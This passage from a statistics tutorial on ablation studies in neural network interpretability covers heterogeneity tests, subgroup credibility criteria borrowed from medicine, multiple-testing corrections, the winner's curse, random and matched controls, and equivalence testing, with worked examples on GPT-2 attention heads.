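A p-value of 0.36 doesn't establish that the head matters equally for all six categories. The 95% confidence interval for τ runs from zero to 0.047 nats, which is nearly as large as the average effect, and the interval for I-squared runs from zero to 85%. If τ were 0.047 nats, partial pooling would leave the estimate for recipes at 0.084.

Suppose the true effect were 0.08 on recipes and 0.04 on everything else. With these standard errors, Q would be significant only about 24% of the time. A planned comparison of recipes with the rest would be significant about 45% of the time, because it tests for one particular difference while Q tests for any. Predicting the difference in advance therefore reduces the number of inputs needed. Reaching 80% power would take almost four times as many inputs with Q, but about 2.3 times as many with the planned comparison.

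*Heterogeneity in Meta-Analyses of Genome-Wide Association Investigations* reports that researchers often use a threshold of 0.10 for Q instead of 0.05, but that the test is still grossly underpowered when there are few studies. Von Hippel points out that power falls further when the studies differ greatly in size. Power would also fall if one category had many more inputs than the others.

I-squared is no more reliable with so few categories. Von Hippel calculated that it averages 12% in meta-analyses of seven studies with no true differences, because the formula sets negative values to zero. The 9% in the example is therefore about what six identical categories would give. When true differences account for 80% of the variance, the average for seven studies can be as low as 52%.

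Language models create the opposite problem because researchers can often collect a huge number of inputs. Suppose the true effects in six categories are 0.048, 0.049, 0.050, 0.050, 0.051 and 0.052, so τ is about 0.0014 nats. The table shows what a researcher could expect to find.

| Inputs per category | Standard error | Typical Q | I-squared | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.02 | 5.0 | 0.5% | 0.0014 |
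| 10,000 | 0.004 | 5.6 | 11% | 0.0014 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0004 | 67.5 | 93% | 0.0014 |

In the last row, no two categories differ by more than 0.004 nats, yet the p-value is below one in a trillion and I-squared is 93%. Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008) showed the same thing in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*. When they artificially enlarged the trials in a real meta-analysis, I-squared rose to nearly 100%, while the estimates of τ² stayed the same on average.

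Neither Q nor I-squared reflects how large a difference would change a decision, a limitation that *Disentangling the GRADE Domains of Inconsistency and Imprecision* lists. For ablation, the researcher should report τ with its confidence interval and compare it with the equivalence margin. With a margin of 0.01 nats, the differences in the table are negligible at every sample size.

### Effects that differ in sign

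Removing a component can also improve the model's predictions on some categories. If a head improves predictions by 0.05 nats on half the inputs and worsens them by 0.05 nats on the other half, its average effect is zero and it looks useless. Statisticians call a change of sign between groups a *qualitative interaction* and a difference only in size a *quantitative interaction*.

Q doesn't distinguish between effects that differ only in size and effects that differ in sign. Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published a test that does in 1985. For each category, the researcher divides the effect by its standard error and squares the result. The researcher then adds up the squares for positive and negative effects separately, and the test statistic is the smaller sum. With six categories, it has to exceed 7.48 for a p-value below 0.05.

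In the original example, every effect is positive, so the smaller sum is zero. If the effect on mathematics were −0.04 instead of 0.04, Q would rise to 22.8, with a p-value of about 0.0004, which would be clear evidence that the head's effect varies. But the smaller sum would be (0.04/0.02)² = 4, with a p-value of about 0.21. That would not be enough to establish that the head harms mathematics, even though −0.04 is two standard errors below zero. An effect of −0.06 would give a sum of 9 and a p-value of about 0.03.

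Changes of sign are rare in medicine, according to a 1991 paper cited in *Is a subgroup effect believable?* (Sun, Briel and colleagues, 2010). Tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, is probably an exception. *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in injured patients where the drug multiplied the risk of death from bleeding by 0.68 if doctors gave it within an hour, by 0.79 between one and three hours, and by 1.44 after that. The p-value for the interaction was below 0.0001.

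There is less reason to expect changes of sign to be rare in networks than in drug trials. Doctors test a drug on patients with a disease they think it helps, and they exclude people it would probably harm. Training only reduces overall loss, so a network can keep a head that helps on common text and does some damage on rare text.

### Aspirin and the signs of the zodiac

The best-known warning about unpredicted subgroups comes from ISIS-2, a trial of two treatments in 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks. *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) reported that 9.4% of patients on aspirin died of vascular causes within five weeks, compared with 11.8% on placebo, a 23% reduction in the odds.

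The group then divided the patients by star sign. Aspirin appeared to raise the odds of death by 9% (standard error 13 points) among those born under Gemini or Libra, but lowered them by 28% (standard error 5 points) among everyone else. EBCTCG, a group that pools breast cancer trials, reports the deaths behind these figures in *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"*. There were 150 deaths on aspirin and 147 on placebo among Geminis and Libras, and 654 on aspirin and 869 on placebo among the other signs.

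A rough calculation from the published percentages gives an interaction test p-value of about 0.003, well below the usual threshold. But there are 66 ways to choose two signs out of twelve, and multiplying the p-value by 66 gives about 0.2. The zodiac result has the same explanation as the recipe result, except that there are far more ways to choose the categories that differ.

In the ISIS-2 trial, aspirin also seemed not to work in people with diabetes or in people who had already had a heart attack. The evidence that these subgroups differed from other patients was only about as strong as the evidence for a difference between star signs. The ISIS-2 group doubted both results because a different trial had suggested the opposite for diabetes, and aspirin clearly prevented further heart attacks in patients who had already had one. For outlying subgroups, the group recommended giving more weight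 to the overall result than to the subgroup's own data, which is what partial pooling does when τ is small.

Schandelmaier and colleagues recount that the first large trial of aspirin after minor strokes found a benefit in men but none in women. The researchers had not predicted that men would benefit more, and later studies failed to confirm the difference. By then, many doctors had withheld aspirin from women with the condition for years. A label such as "recipe head" could lead to similar mistakes if someone edited the head on the assumption that the change would affect only recipes.

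### Medicine's criteria for a credible subgroup effect

Sun and colleagues proposed eleven criteria for judging claims of subgroup effects. A later review, *Credibility of claims of subgroup effects in randomised controlled trials* (Sun, Briel and colleagues, 2012), applied ten criteria to 64 published claims and found that 54 met four or fewer. Only six had a significant interaction test.

ICEMAN reduces the list to five main questions for a single trial. According to *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* (2020), users end by rating the claim's credibility from very low to high, and the p-value counts no more than the other answers. The tranexamic acid result rates only moderate, partly because no earlier trial had a similar result. The table combines the lists and adds a requirement from recent lung cancer guidelines.

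| Criterion in medicine | Equivalent for ablation | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup defined before treatment | Define the category without using the ablated network's output | Yes |
| Comparison within one study | Use the same network and ablation method for every category | Yes |
| Hypothesis and direction stated in advance | Write down which category should lose more | Yes |
| Support from earlier studies | Find the same difference in earlier ablations | Yes |
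| Few subgroups tested | Count every category and grouping tried | Partly |
| Chance an unlikely explanation | Report the interaction test and the size of the difference | Partly |
| Independent of other subgroup effects | Check that brackets or length don't explain the difference | Yes |
| Large difference | Compare the difference with the margin in nats | Yes |
| Similar result on related outcomes | Use a second scale and a second ablation method | Partly |
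| No arbitrary cutoffs | Analyze bracket density itself, not "high" and "low" | Yes |
| Biological rationale | Show what the head computes | Partly |
| Subgroups balanced at randomization | None | No |
| Treatment works overall | None | No |

The first criterion is easy to break by accident. Sun and colleagues describe a trial in which intensive insulin treatment seemed to raise the death rate among patients who left intensive care within three days, from 18.9% to 26.5%, and to lower it among those who stayed longer, from 52.5% to 43.0%. But the treatment affected how long patients stayed, so the subgroups in the two arms contained different kinds of patients. The same problem would arise if a researcher sorted a model's answers into code and prose after removing a head, because the removal could change which questions the model answered with code. Selecting the inputs that the model got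 right before the removal and wrong after it is worse, since this practically guarantees a positive loss.

Few trials meet the criterion of correctly predicting the direction of a difference between groups. In the 2012 review, 26 of the 64 claims had a clear hypothesis before the trial, but only four had correctly predicted which group would benefit more. Predicting only that an effect "may vary by type of text" is almost uninformative, because it doesn't specify which type will show the larger effect.

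ICEMAN's limits on the number of subgroups make less sense for networks. Trials get its best rating if they test three or fewer characteristics or correct for the number, and its worst if they test more than ten without a correction. Testing a hundred categories on a language model takes little work and may turn up something unexpected. The researcher can then treat the category with the strongest result as a hypothesis and test it on held-out data. Schandelmaier and colleagues describe a trial of surgery on the neck arteries that tested more than 20 characteristics and found less benefit in patients taking low-dose aspirin. Another trial then randomly assigned patients to low or high doses of aspirin, but the low-dose group did better.

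The p-value criterion needs a similar change. ICEMAN divides interaction p-values at 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005, thresholds that its developers call arbitrary. In a trial with a limited number of patients, a very small p-value usually means a fairly large difference. With a million inputs, even a tiny difference can produce one, so the confidence interval for the difference in nats matters more.

A researcher can check independence by putting both explanations into one regression. Sun and colleagues did this for a trial of two ways to repair a broken shin bone, where the better method seemed to depend on whether the patient smoked. Smokers might have had different kinds of fracture, so the researchers added an interaction between treatment and fracture type. The p-value for the interaction between treatment and smoking rose only from 0.001 to 0.006. For the head, the regression would include recipes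 and, for example, the share of numbers in the text.

In ablation, agreement between related outcomes is weaker evidence than it may seem, because log probability and log odds come from the same two runs on the same inputs and so share much of their sampling error. Disagreement between outcomes is more informative. For example, in ISIS-1, an earlier heart attack trial that EBCTCG also lists, the drug atenolol seemed to help Leos most when researchers counted deaths up to the day after treatment began. When they counted deaths over the first week, only Scorpios showed a significant benefit.

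A plausible mechanism is also weak support on its own. *Challenges and Solutions to Pre- and Post-Randomization Subgroup Analyses* (Desai, Pieper and Mahaffey, 2014) reports the statistician Douglas Altman's view that clinical researchers can always find a biological explanation for a result. People who interpret networks can probably do the same, since Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators often found themes in random directions. A mechanism should count for more if it predicts the effect on inputs the researcher hasn't tested yet.

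Two criteria from clinical trials don't apply to ablation studies. The first is balance between the treatment groups within each subgroup, which trials sometimes ensure when they assign patients. An ablation study has nothing to balance, because each input is its own control. The second is that the treatment must work overall before anyone looks at subgroups. Ninomiya, Miura and colleagues (2025) require this in *How to report and discuss subgroup analyses in clinical practice guidelines?* because researchers whose trial has failed may search for a subgroup in which the treatment seems to work. But a component that serves only one category should have a small average effect. If removing a head raises the loss by 0.30 nats on recipes and doesn't change it on 49 other categories of equal size, the average increase is 0.006 nats, and a researcher who followed the rule could easily discard the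 head before looking at recipes.

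## Guarding against chance when many components are tested

The surest way to find a head that serves only one category is to test every head on every category. For GPT-2's 144 attention heads and six categories, this takes 864 tests, each comparing a head's effect on one category with its effect on the other five. If no head had any preference among the categories, about 43 of these tests (5%) would still give a p-value below 0.05. A researcher could easily report all 43 results as evidence of specialized heads and suggest a plausible function for each.

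*The roles, challenges, and merits of the p value* gives the general formulas. For N tests at a threshold of α, the expected number of false positives is N × α. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − (1 − α)^N. At α = 0.05, this is 51% for 14 tests and practically 100% for 864.

### Three ways to correct a list of p-values

Suppose a researcher tests whether each of eight heads has a larger effect on code than on prose. The table lists the p-values from smallest to largest, each with its threshold under each of three common methods.

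| Head | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 4 | 0.027 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
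| Heads that pass | 6 uncorrected | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The *Bonferroni* correction sets the threshold for every p-value at 0.05 divided by the number of tests, here eight. The *Holm* method uses that threshold for the smallest p-value, then divides 0.05 by seven for the next, by six for the one after that, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold, which here is the fourth.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one a threshold of 0.05 times its rank, divided by the number of tests. It finds the largest p-value that is below its own threshold, then counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. Here the fifth head's p-value is below its threshold, so the fourth head also passes, even though its p-value of 0.027 is above its threshold of 0.025.

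Bonferroni and Holm both limit the probability of any false positive on the list to 5%. Holm never accepts fewer heads than Bonferroni, so it is the better choice for a list of p-values. Benjamini-Hochberg limits the *false discovery rate*, the average share of false positives among the accepted heads. With a 5% limit, about five of 100 accepted heads may be false positives, and the method doesn't identify which ones.

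That makes Benjamini-Hochberg suitable for drawing up a shortlist, but less so for a claim about one head. Brinster, Köttgen and colleagues (2018), in *Control procedures and estimators of the false discovery rate*, recommend Bonferroni or Holm when researchers retest a small number of hypotheses. They split a collection of genetic studies of kidney function in two, and used the first part to choose 57 regions of the genome to retest in the second. The q-value method, a more lenient relative of Benjamini-Hochberg, accepted all 57, including one whose effect had changed direction. The method relies on an estimate of how many of the hypotheses are false leads, and that estimate is poor when the list is short.

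For 864 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.000058, so an estimate has to be about 4.0 standard errors from zero instead of 2.0. Keeping 80% power then takes only about three times as many inputs. The first worked example, with an interaction of 0.20 nats and a p-value of around two in a million, would easily meet this threshold.

Correction for multiple testing does not eliminate most findings when many of the effects are real. *What topological and geometric structure do biological foundation models learn?* applied corrections to 141 hypotheses about the internal vectors of models trained on biological data. Of these, 84 passed the Benjamini-Hochberg correction and 67 passed the Bonferroni correction.

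### Heads whose results depend on one another

The 864 tests are not independent, because the researcher runs the same inputs for every head. An unusual batch of code can raise the measured effects of many heads at once. Bonferroni and Holm keep their guarantee under any dependence, but they may be stricter than necessary. If all 144 heads gave identical results, there would be only one head to test, but Bonferroni would still correct for 144. Geneticists have the same problem with neighboring stretches of DNA. Brinster and colleagues explain that geneticists often divide 0.05 by an estimate of the number of independent tests, about a million for people of European ancestry, rather than by the several million tests they run.

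The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for tests with a certain kind of positive dependence. Comparing each category with the other five creates negative dependence, since a chance excess on recipes makes the other categories look worse. The *Benjamini-Yekutieli* version allows for any dependence, but it divides every threshold by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, where n is the number of tests. That sum is 2.7 for eight tests and 7.3 for 864. On the list above, this version accepts only two heads, fewer than Holm does.

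A permutation test accounts for the dependence directly. The researcher shuffles the category labels among the inputs but keeps each input's 144 ablation effects together. After each shuffle, they divide all 864 differences by their standard errors and record the largest result. A head passes if its real result exceeds 95% of these maxima. This limits the probability of any false positive to about 5%, and it is less strict than Bonferroni when the heads' results are closely related.

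### A correction needs valid p-values

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) reports a search of this kind on TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Knauer and Rodner gave the model emergency department patients' records and looked for neurons that respond to only one kind of diagnosis, such as injuries from transport accidents.

For each neuron and diagnosis, they calculated how much the neuron's activation reveals about whether a patient has the diagnosis. They ranked the 2,304 neurons on this measure for each diagnosis. A neuron's *surprisal* for a diagnosis is −ln of the share of neurons that rank at least as high, so the top neuron's surprisal is ln 2,304, or 7.74. Its *selectivity* is its surprisal for that diagnosis divided by the sum of its surprisals for all the diagnoses.

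For each of four prediction tasks, Knauer and Rodner derived a p-value for each of the two measures and applied a Bonferroni correction, multiplying the smaller p-value by twice the number of neuron-diagnosis pairs. For predicting transfers to intensive care, the best neuron had a selectivity of 0.73 for congenital malformations, with a corrected p-value of about two in a million. For predicting hospital admission, the best neuron had a selectivity of 0.62 for transport accidents (p = 0.006). The best neurons for the other two tasks were not significant.

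The Bonferroni correction is strict enough, but the p-values come from a selectivity formula that treats a neuron's surprisals for different diagnoses as independent. This assumption is probably false, and Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that real networks and diagnoses have structure that breaks it. Bonferroni allows for dependence between tests, but it doesn't correct errors in the p-values themselves. Those errors could be large, because very small p-values are especially sensitive to such assumptions. Shuffling the diagnoses among the patients would be a safer way to calculate the p-values.

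Even if the p-values are right, a selectivity of 0.73 is well below that of a neuron that responds to only one diagnosis, as Knauer and Rodner point out. They also measured only the neurons' activity, not the effect of removing them.

### Why the best head looks better than it is

The largest estimated effect is likely to be too high, as it was for recipes in the earlier example, and correcting the p-value does not fix this. Suppose each of GPT-2's 144 heads matters as much for code as for prose, and each interaction has a standard error of 0.028 nats. The largest of the 144 estimates will then average about 2.6 standard errors above zero, so the head it belongs to will seem to matter about 0.07 nats more for code than for prose.

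This is known as the *winner's curse*. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for it, in a study of systems that try several changes and keep the one that scores best:

average overestimate = (1 − r) × s × k.

Here s is the standard deviation of the measured effects, r is the share of their variance that comes from true differences, and k is the average largest value among as many draws from a standard normal distribution as there are heads (2.6 for 144 heads). If the heads' true interactions have a standard deviation of 0.02 nats, then s is 0.034 and r is 0.34. The head with the largest measured effect will appear to be about 0.09 nats above the average head, but its true lead will be only about 0.03 nats.

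Partial pooling uses the same fraction r to shrink an estimate, so pooling across heads would correct the bias if the true effects followed a bell curve. They may not, since a few heads often matter far more than the rest. Estimating the chosen head's effect again on held-out inputs does not require this assumption. The sampling error in those inputs had no influence on the choice of head, so the new estimate is correct on average.

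Neuroscientists call the alternative *circular analysis* or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) gives the example of a treatment that has no overall effect on a population of neurons. The researchers divide the neurons by their activity before the treatment and then find a significant interaction. The division can produce this interaction by itself, because neurons whose activity was unusually low or high by chance would tend to move back toward the average anyway.

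Held-out data also reduces the number of tests to correct for. If the researcher takes only one head and one predicted category to the held-out set, they run one test instead of 864. With five heads and all six categories, they run 30. But this works only if the two sets are separate. If they share prompt templates, a quirk of one template can favor the same head in both. And if the researcher chooses another head after a disappointing result, the second set is no longer held out.

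Splitting a fixed amount of data makes the estimate from each half less precise. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomized experiments, found in simulations that the winner's curse is worst when samples are small, data are noisy and the options perform similarly. When one option is clearly ahead, the bias is already small, and correcting it can add enough noise to make the estimate worse. This trade-off matters for rare categories and handwritten prompts. For ordinary text or code, a researcher can collect a second sample instead of splitting the first.

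### Random heads, heads from the same layers, and random networks

Held-out data can confirm that removing five particular heads raises the loss on code, but removing any other five might raise it too. Researchers therefore compare the result with one or more of the following.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The same number of random components | Do these components matter more than others in the network? |
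| Matched controls from the same layers | Do they matter more than their neighbors, or do they just come from important layers? |
| The same analysis on a network with random weights | Would the method report such components in a network that has learned nothing? |

For the first two, the researcher draws many control sets and counts how many have an effect at least as large as the chosen set's. If k of B control sets do, the p-value is (1 + k)/(1 + B).

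One control set is not enough. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) studied heads suspected of causing unfair answers in Qwen-2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba. The intact model gave unfair answers to 76% of the test questions. Removing ten random heads from the same layers as the suspected heads resulted in rates from 64% to 100%, depending on which ten were removed. A researcher with a single control set could have concluded that removing random heads makes the model fairer, or that it makes every answer unfair.

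Alam recommends using at least ten control sets and reporting the range of their results. Ten are enough to show how much random sets vary, but the smallest p-value possible with ten is 1/11, or about 0.09. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least 20 sets.

Random controls can overturn a claim. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) examined Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. He ranked its 324 heads by how well their attention matched known links between genes and their regulators, then tested how well the model's attention predicted the effects of switching genes off after some heads were removed. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the top 50 heads lowered the score from 0.704 to 0.701, which was not statistically significant, while removing 20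 random heads lowered it to 0.697 (p < 10⁻⁸).

So the supposedly regulatory heads seem to matter less for this task than ordinary ones, but the p-value makes this look more certain than it is. It appears to reflect variation among the 280 genes tested, not among random sets of heads, and a different random set of 20 might have done less damage.

Controls matched by layer are a stricter comparison when the chosen heads are concentrated in a few layers. Removing a head in the first layer changes the input to every later layer, so it may do more damage than removing a typical head, whatever the head's function. However, there is evidence that matched controls can fail in early layers.

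The third comparison tests the method rather than the components. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for how many it tested.

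The paper repeats the mistake on a BERT model with random weights. The experimenters ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the network, reduced each layer's activations to their main directions of variation, and checked whether each direction correlated with the review being positive or negative. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05, even though the network was untrained. The paper calls this the easy case because a Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg correction should remove these weak correlations.

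Large effects are the harder case. In a second experiment in the paper, simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from each layer's activations. With trained BERT, every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network still receives the words of each sentence, and presumably preserves enough information about them for a classifier to use. Correcting for multiple tests would not help here, because the classifiers really do predict sentiment. The mistake would be to compare them only with guessing and conclude that BERT's training explains their success.

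The result also depends on how much of the network the researcher randomizes. The paper's test for the location of named places kept a small language model's trained word vectors and randomized only the layers above them. The word vectors alone contained much geographical information, and the trained layers clearly outperformed the random ones only near the end of the network.

These experiments measured what a classifier can decode from the activations, so they are most relevant to methods that choose components by activity. LAPE, for instance, keeps the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, so it would very likely label some neurons in a random network as "language neurons" too. Comparison with a random network is less informative for ablation, because a random network gives every token about the same low probability, and removing a head has almost no effect on any category. Randomly chosen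 heads and matched heads from the trained network are stricter controls.

### An audit of copying heads in GPT-2

Huang's audit, from October 2026, combines most of these safeguards. It began with the coding mistake described earlier, in which the code zeroed values after the output projection had already mixed the heads. Huang measured the effect of "removing" each of GPT-2's 144 heads with the faulty code and with a corrected version. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and their five most important heads did not overlap. No statistical correction could have fixed the faulty results, because the code had not removed any head.

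In the copying task, each prompt contained four common words and a period, then the first three words again, and the model had to supply the fourth. Huang generated 200 prompts and divided them into a discovery half and a held-out half before measuring anything. Huang used the discovery half only to choose the five heads whose removal produced the largest loss. Three are in GPT-2's first layer, one is in the second, and one is in the last.

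On the held-out half, removing one of these five heads lowered the log probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 nats (95% confidence interval 0.353 to 0.474). Huang then drew 1,000 random sets of five heads and another 1,000 matched sets, which replaced each chosen head with a different one from its layer. None of these sets had an average effect close to that of the chosen five. The ranking of all 144 heads was also almost the same in both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974, so chance had little influence on which heads were chosen. Huang removed the heads one at a time, so these averages don't measure the effect of removing all five together.

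To test whether the heads are specific to copying, Huang also measured their effect on 200 simple additions and subtracted it from their effect on copying. Huang then repeated the whole procedure on DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2 that has 72 heads. The table shows the results for both models, with all losses in nats.

| | GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on copying: chosen heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
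| Loss on copying: random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Loss on copying: matched heads | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Copying minus addition: chosen heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Copying minus addition: random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| p-value for the last difference, against random heads | 0.078 | 0.001 |

In GPT-2, the chosen heads' effect on addition must have been about 0.27 nats, two-thirds of their effect on copying. The difference between the tasks, 0.139 nats, was larger than in most random sets, but not by enough to reach the usual significance threshold. Huang then repeated the procedure once with 500 examples per task, having committed in advance to reporting the result. The heads still mattered far more for copying than the controls did, but the difference between the tasks fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, the difference was large and no random set matched it.

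Huang got the p-value of 0.078 by comparing the chosen heads with random sets of other heads, not from the interaction test described earlier, which compares inputs. The middle 90% of the random sets ran from −0.130 to 0.163, so differences between two tasks as large as the observed 0.139 are fairly common in GPT-2. An interaction test might well have found that difference significant, because the estimate for copying has a standard error of only about 0.03 nats. The chosen heads may therefore well matter more for copying than for addition without being unusual among GPT-2's heads.

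The bigger weakness is the choice of addition as the control. GPT-2 got none of the sums right and typically gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.0006. Removing a head can still lower that probability, for example by making the model less likely to answer with a number at all. But it can't show whether the head is useful for adding, because the model can't add. The same applies to DistilGPT2, so even its strong result shows only that the heads matter more for copying than for a task the model always fails. A control task that both models do well, such as completing common phrases, would be much more informative.

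### Checking the results before the test is finished

Choosing among components makes a false positive more likely, and so does watching the results come in and stopping once they look significant. A researcher who checks the p-value ten times at equal intervals, and stops if it is ever below 0.05, has about a 19% chance of a false positive instead of 5%. Ordinary confidence intervals have the same problem, because their coverage is guaranteed only for a sample size fixed in advance.

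In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Amir Asiaee recommends *confidence sequences*. These are intervals that the researcher can update after every input, and there is a 95% probability that all of them contain the true mean. The researcher can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop at any time.

The simplest version divides the permitted 5% error among all possible sample sizes. The share for n inputs is 0.05 × 6/(π²n²), so the total never exceeds 0.05 however long the test runs. For scores between 0 and 1, the interval after 1,000 inputs extends 0.095 on either side of the estimate, compared with 0.043 for the same type of interval with a sample size fixed in advance.

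This version gives intervals that are too wide to detect most ablation effects. It requires scores with known limits, so the researcher would have to cap d to a range such as −1 to 1 nat. After 1,000 inputs, the interval would then extend 0.19 nats either way, which is too wide to detect an effect of 0.03.

Asiaee's second version is narrower when the scores vary little. It uses an imaginary gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on whether each new score will be above or below a proposed mean. If the proposed mean is correct, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The researcher can therefore reject every proposed mean that would have let the gambler reach 20 dollars.

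Asiaee tried both versions on GPT-2, using sentences where the model has to work out which of two people received something. He altered the sentences so that the model could no longer do this, then restored the outputs of 13 heads from the original run. The simple version needed 1,875 examples to establish that these heads recover at least 90% of the model's original preference for the right name, while the betting version needed 102.

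Confidence sequences don't correct for the number of components, so a researcher who scans many heads has to divide the 5% among them as well. For 864 tests, this widens the simple interval after 1,000 inputs only from 0.095 to 0.111. The researcher can also stop testing heads that are clearly ruled out and use the remaining runs on the others.

Capping d is riskier when the aim is to find specialized heads. If a head has a huge effect on a few inputs and none on the rest, the cap removes most of that effect from the average. The researcher should therefore look separately at the inputs that reach the cap, since they may all belong to the one category the head serves.

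## Showing that other inputs do not need the component

Claiming that a head serves only code also means claiming that removing it does almost no harm on other inputs. Researchers often support this second claim with a non-significant result, such as a p-value of 0.8 for the change in loss on prose. But a small or noisy sample can give a large p-value even when the head matters for prose, so the claim needs a test that such a sample would fail.

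### Two one-sided tests

The *two one-sided tests* procedure, or TOST, tests whether the data contradict the assumption that the effect is too large to ignore, whereas the usual test starts from the assumption that the effect is zero. The researcher first sets an equivalence margin, then tests whether the true effect is below the margin and whether it is above minus the margin. Both tests have to be significant at the 5% level, so the p-value to report is the larger of the two.

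The two tests give the same result as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin on both sides of zero. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error rate at one end.

Suppose removing the head raises the loss on prose by an average of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of d is 0.4 nats, and the margin is 0.02 nats. The table shows the outcome if the researcher gets this same estimate from samples of different sizes.

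| Prose inputs | Standard error | 90% interval | p-value against zero | TOST p-value | Negligible effect shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.020 | −0.028 to 0.038 | 0.80 | 0.23 | No |
| 6,400 | 0.005 | −0.003 to 0.013 | 0.32 | 0.001 | Yes |
| 100,000 | 0.0013 | 0.003 to 0.007 | 0.0001 | Below 0.0001 | Yes |

With 400 inputs, the true loss could easily be 0.03 nats, despite the p-value of 0.80. No estimate from a sample this small could pass, because the interval is wider than the range between the margins. Passing becomes possible at about 1,100 inputs, but an 80% chance of passing requires about 3,400, even if the true effect is exactly zero.

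In the last row, the effect is statistically significant but negligible. The head contributes something to prose, but less than the researcher had decided would matter.

### Setting the margin

The researcher has to choose the margin before measuring the effect, since almost any result passes if the margin is wide enough. One approach is to base the margin on how large an increase in loss would matter in use. An increase of 0.02 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 2%, and someone who plans to delete the head from a working model can decide whether that is acceptable.

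Another approach is to set the margin at a loss on prose that most matched controls stay below. Passing the test then shows only that prose needs the head no more than it needs an ordinary head. Ordinary heads can be useful too, so this margin may allow a loss that would matter in use.

Setting the margin at a fraction of the effect on the target, such as a tenth, is a problem because a larger effect on code would then allow more damage to prose.

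### Equivalence tests in published work on neural networks

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) is a good example of reporting. It studies mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small subnetworks, and tests whether five related ways of choosing the subnetworks lead to equally good predictions. Ternovtsii and Bilak set a margin of 0.03 nats, or about one point of perplexity for their models. All ten pairs of methods passed. Six pairs differed by a statistically detectable amount, but the largest difference was 0.023 nats.

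They also included a comparison that they expected to fail. A standard method with more parameters had a loss 0.033 nats lower than the best of the five, just outside the margin. An ablation study could do the same by testing a head that is useful on all inputs, and that head should fail the test on prose.

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) compares a simple and a more complex classifier for reading a signal from a model's activations. Across ten models, the two classifiers' scores (a type of correlation) were equivalent within a margin of 0.03. The scores from each model's three best layers differed by less than 0.015, and Carmichael doubled that figure to set the margin. Like a margin based on matched controls, it reflects how much the results vary with a choice that shouldn't matter.

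Readers may disagree with whatever margin is chosen, so *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, reports the smallest margin at which its data would pass the test. For a positive estimate, this margin is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. In the worked example, it is 0.038 nats with 400 inputs and 0.013 nats with 6,400, so neither sample is large enough for a reader who sets the limit at 0.01 nats.

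None of these papers tested removing a component. No published ablation study appears to use an equivalence test to show that other categories don't need the component.

### Every other category has to pass

An exclusive effect requires a negligible loss in every other category tested. Suppose a researcher tests news, fiction, recipes, legal text and mathematics, with 6,400 inputs each. The first four meet this requirement, but the estimated loss on mathematics is 0.015 nats, with an interval from 0.007 to 0.023. The interval includes values on both sides of the 0.02 margin, so the test neither establishes nor refutes the exclusive claim. More data would probably settle the question.

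These tests don't need a Bonferroni correction, because the claim requires all of them to pass. The correction is for cases where any one success would support the claim. Requiring every test to pass does lower power. If each of five independent tests has an 80% chance of passing, all five pass only 33% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 5,400 inputs per category instead of 3,400, assuming the true effects are zero.

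The researcher should test each of the other categories separately, because a pooled average can hide a large increase in loss on one of them. Averaging within a category can also hide a large increase, since an average of 0.005 nats on prose could come from 0.1 nats on one passage in twenty, perhaps those that contain dates. The researcher should therefore also run a separate test on the inputs in each category where the head is most active.

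The head may still matter for categories that nobody has tested. A researcher who has tested code and the five categories above can say that the head affects only code among those six, but not that it serves only code. The claim should name the six categories, because readers will otherwise assume that it covers all inputs.

### When other components make up for the loss

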